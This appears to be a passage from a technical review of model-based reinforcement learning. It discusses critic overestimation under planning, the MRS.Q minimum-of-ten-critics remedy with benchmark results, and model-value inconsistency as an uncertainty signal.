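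The critic's estimates go wrong because the planner chooses the actions in the recorded data, while the critic's training target uses the policy's action in the next state. If the planner never takes that action, the data cannot correct the critic's estimate of it. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) points out that an agent acting greedily on the critic would soon visit an overrated state and correct the error. A planner can avoid that state indefinitely, and the inflated estimate then spreads to earlier states through their training targets.

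Chang and colleagues compared the critics' estimates with real returns in the simulator. Adding the planner to MR.Q caused overestimates in nearly every task. The one task where planning helped, the four-legged Ant, had the smallest overestimate. TD-MPC2's overestimates were lower overall but remained high on the five tasks where planning hurt it.

Critics can also underestimate the value of actions. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found that TD-MPC2's critic undervalued a stronger agent's actions on a task with a simulated running dog. Making the critic more pessimistic would worsen that error.

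#### The lowest of ten estimates

The remedy, an algorithm called MRS.Q, trains ten critics and uses the lowest estimate in the target:

$$Q(s,a)\approx r+\gamma\min_{i\in\{1,\dots,10\}}Q_i\big(s',\pi(s')\big)$$

The planner uses the same minimum at the end of each imagined plan. If the ten estimates are drawn independently from a bell curve centered on 50, the lowest is typically about 48.5 when the standard deviation is 1 and about 19 when it is 20. The minimum therefore penalizes disagreement among critics rather than among dynamics models. It needs no threshold, and the planner stays in control.

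The table gives average scores after a million steps, with ten runs per task. Gym scores are relative to a standard model-free algorithm, and the others are returns divided by 1,000.

| Benchmark | MR.Q, no planning | MR.Q with planning | MRS.Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym (5 robots) | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control (28 tasks) | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| HumanoidBench without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
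| HumanoidBench with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

MRS.Q recovered most or all of the performance lost through planning. Compared with not planning, it was clearly better only on the humanoid tasks. On Gym the confidence intervals overlapped, and on DeepMind Control it was slightly worse. It also took 53 hours to train on one task where MR.Q took 10, mostly because of the planning.

Reducing the ten critics to two lowered the Gym score by 0.63, and using their mean inside the planner lowered it by 0.33. These ablations support the explanation, but they all keep the planner. Testing MR.Q with ten critics and no planning would show how much of the gain on the humanoids comes from planning. Taking the minimum of ten critics in TD-MPC2 raised its scores by only 0.02 to 0.11, so overestimation was probably not its only problem.

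Other researchers train the policy to imitate the planner, which brings the actions in the critic's targets closer to those in the data. Chang and colleagues object that the planner's choices change too quickly during training to be a good target. *DPMPC* (2026) attributes the problem to the policy instead, because a planner's choices can cluster around several different actions, and the policy can match them only if its distribution is flexible enough. Imitation can still work well. BMPC, for example, scored 0.86 on DeepMind Control, above both MR.Q and MRS.Q.

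### Conflict between the model and the critic

An agent with only one model and one critic can still check them against each other. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, estimate the value of a state several times, imagining a different number of steps k before using the critic:

$$\hat v_k(s)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma^{i-1}\hat r_i+\gamma^{k}\hat v(\hat s_k)\Big]$$

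With k = 0, this is the critic's model-free estimate. The signal is the standard deviation of the estimates around their average v̄:

$$\sigma(s)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n}\big(\hat v_k(s)-\bar v(s)\big)^2}$$

If the model and the critic were both exactly right, every k would give the same estimate, so a large spread means at least one of them is wrong. Estimates of 10, 12 and 20, like the three value targets in the STEVE example, have an inconsistency of 4.3. Because the signal compares values, prediction errors that do not affect reward do not change it.

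Filos and colleagues trained an agent called Muesli on varying numbers of levels from five video games, then measured the inconsistency over one to five imagined steps. It was low on the training levels and higher on new ones. As the number of training levels grew, the inconsistency on new levels fell and the agent's scores on them rose. An explicit ensemble of five critics behaved similarly, though in a single run. Filos and colleagues did not aim to beat such ensembles, and they report average inconsistency instead of an AUROC. They also added fixed random networks to Muesli's value and reward predictions to make these vary more in unfamiliar states, so part of the inconsistency came from those networks.

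A second test changed the dynamics of a five-by-five grid after training, raising the chance that a random action would replace the agent's own from 10% to 50%. The training data had left out one corner. A policy that always took the action with the lowest inconsistency still tended to avoid that corner, so the signal can steer an agent away from unfamiliar states even when its movements become unreliable. However, the grid had no rewards, so the test could not measure whether caution preserves performance. It also did not measure whether the signal rises when the dynamics change.

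This signal is hard to use in a gate because it does not identify which component is wrong. If the critic is wrong, falling back on it makes matters worse. Averaging the estimates avoids having to choose between them. In five small Atari-style games, a planning agent that averaged over one to five imagined steps was compared with versions that used only one step or only five. The averaging agent scored highest on four games and roughly tied with the one-step version on the fifth. The five-step version did worst on every game.

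The model and the critic can also agree and both be wrong. For example, Dreamer trains its critic on imagined rollouts, which makes the critic consistent with the model whether or not the model is accurate. And if the networks are frozen and the inputs still look familiar, neither model-value inconsistency nor ensemble disagreement responds to changed physics.
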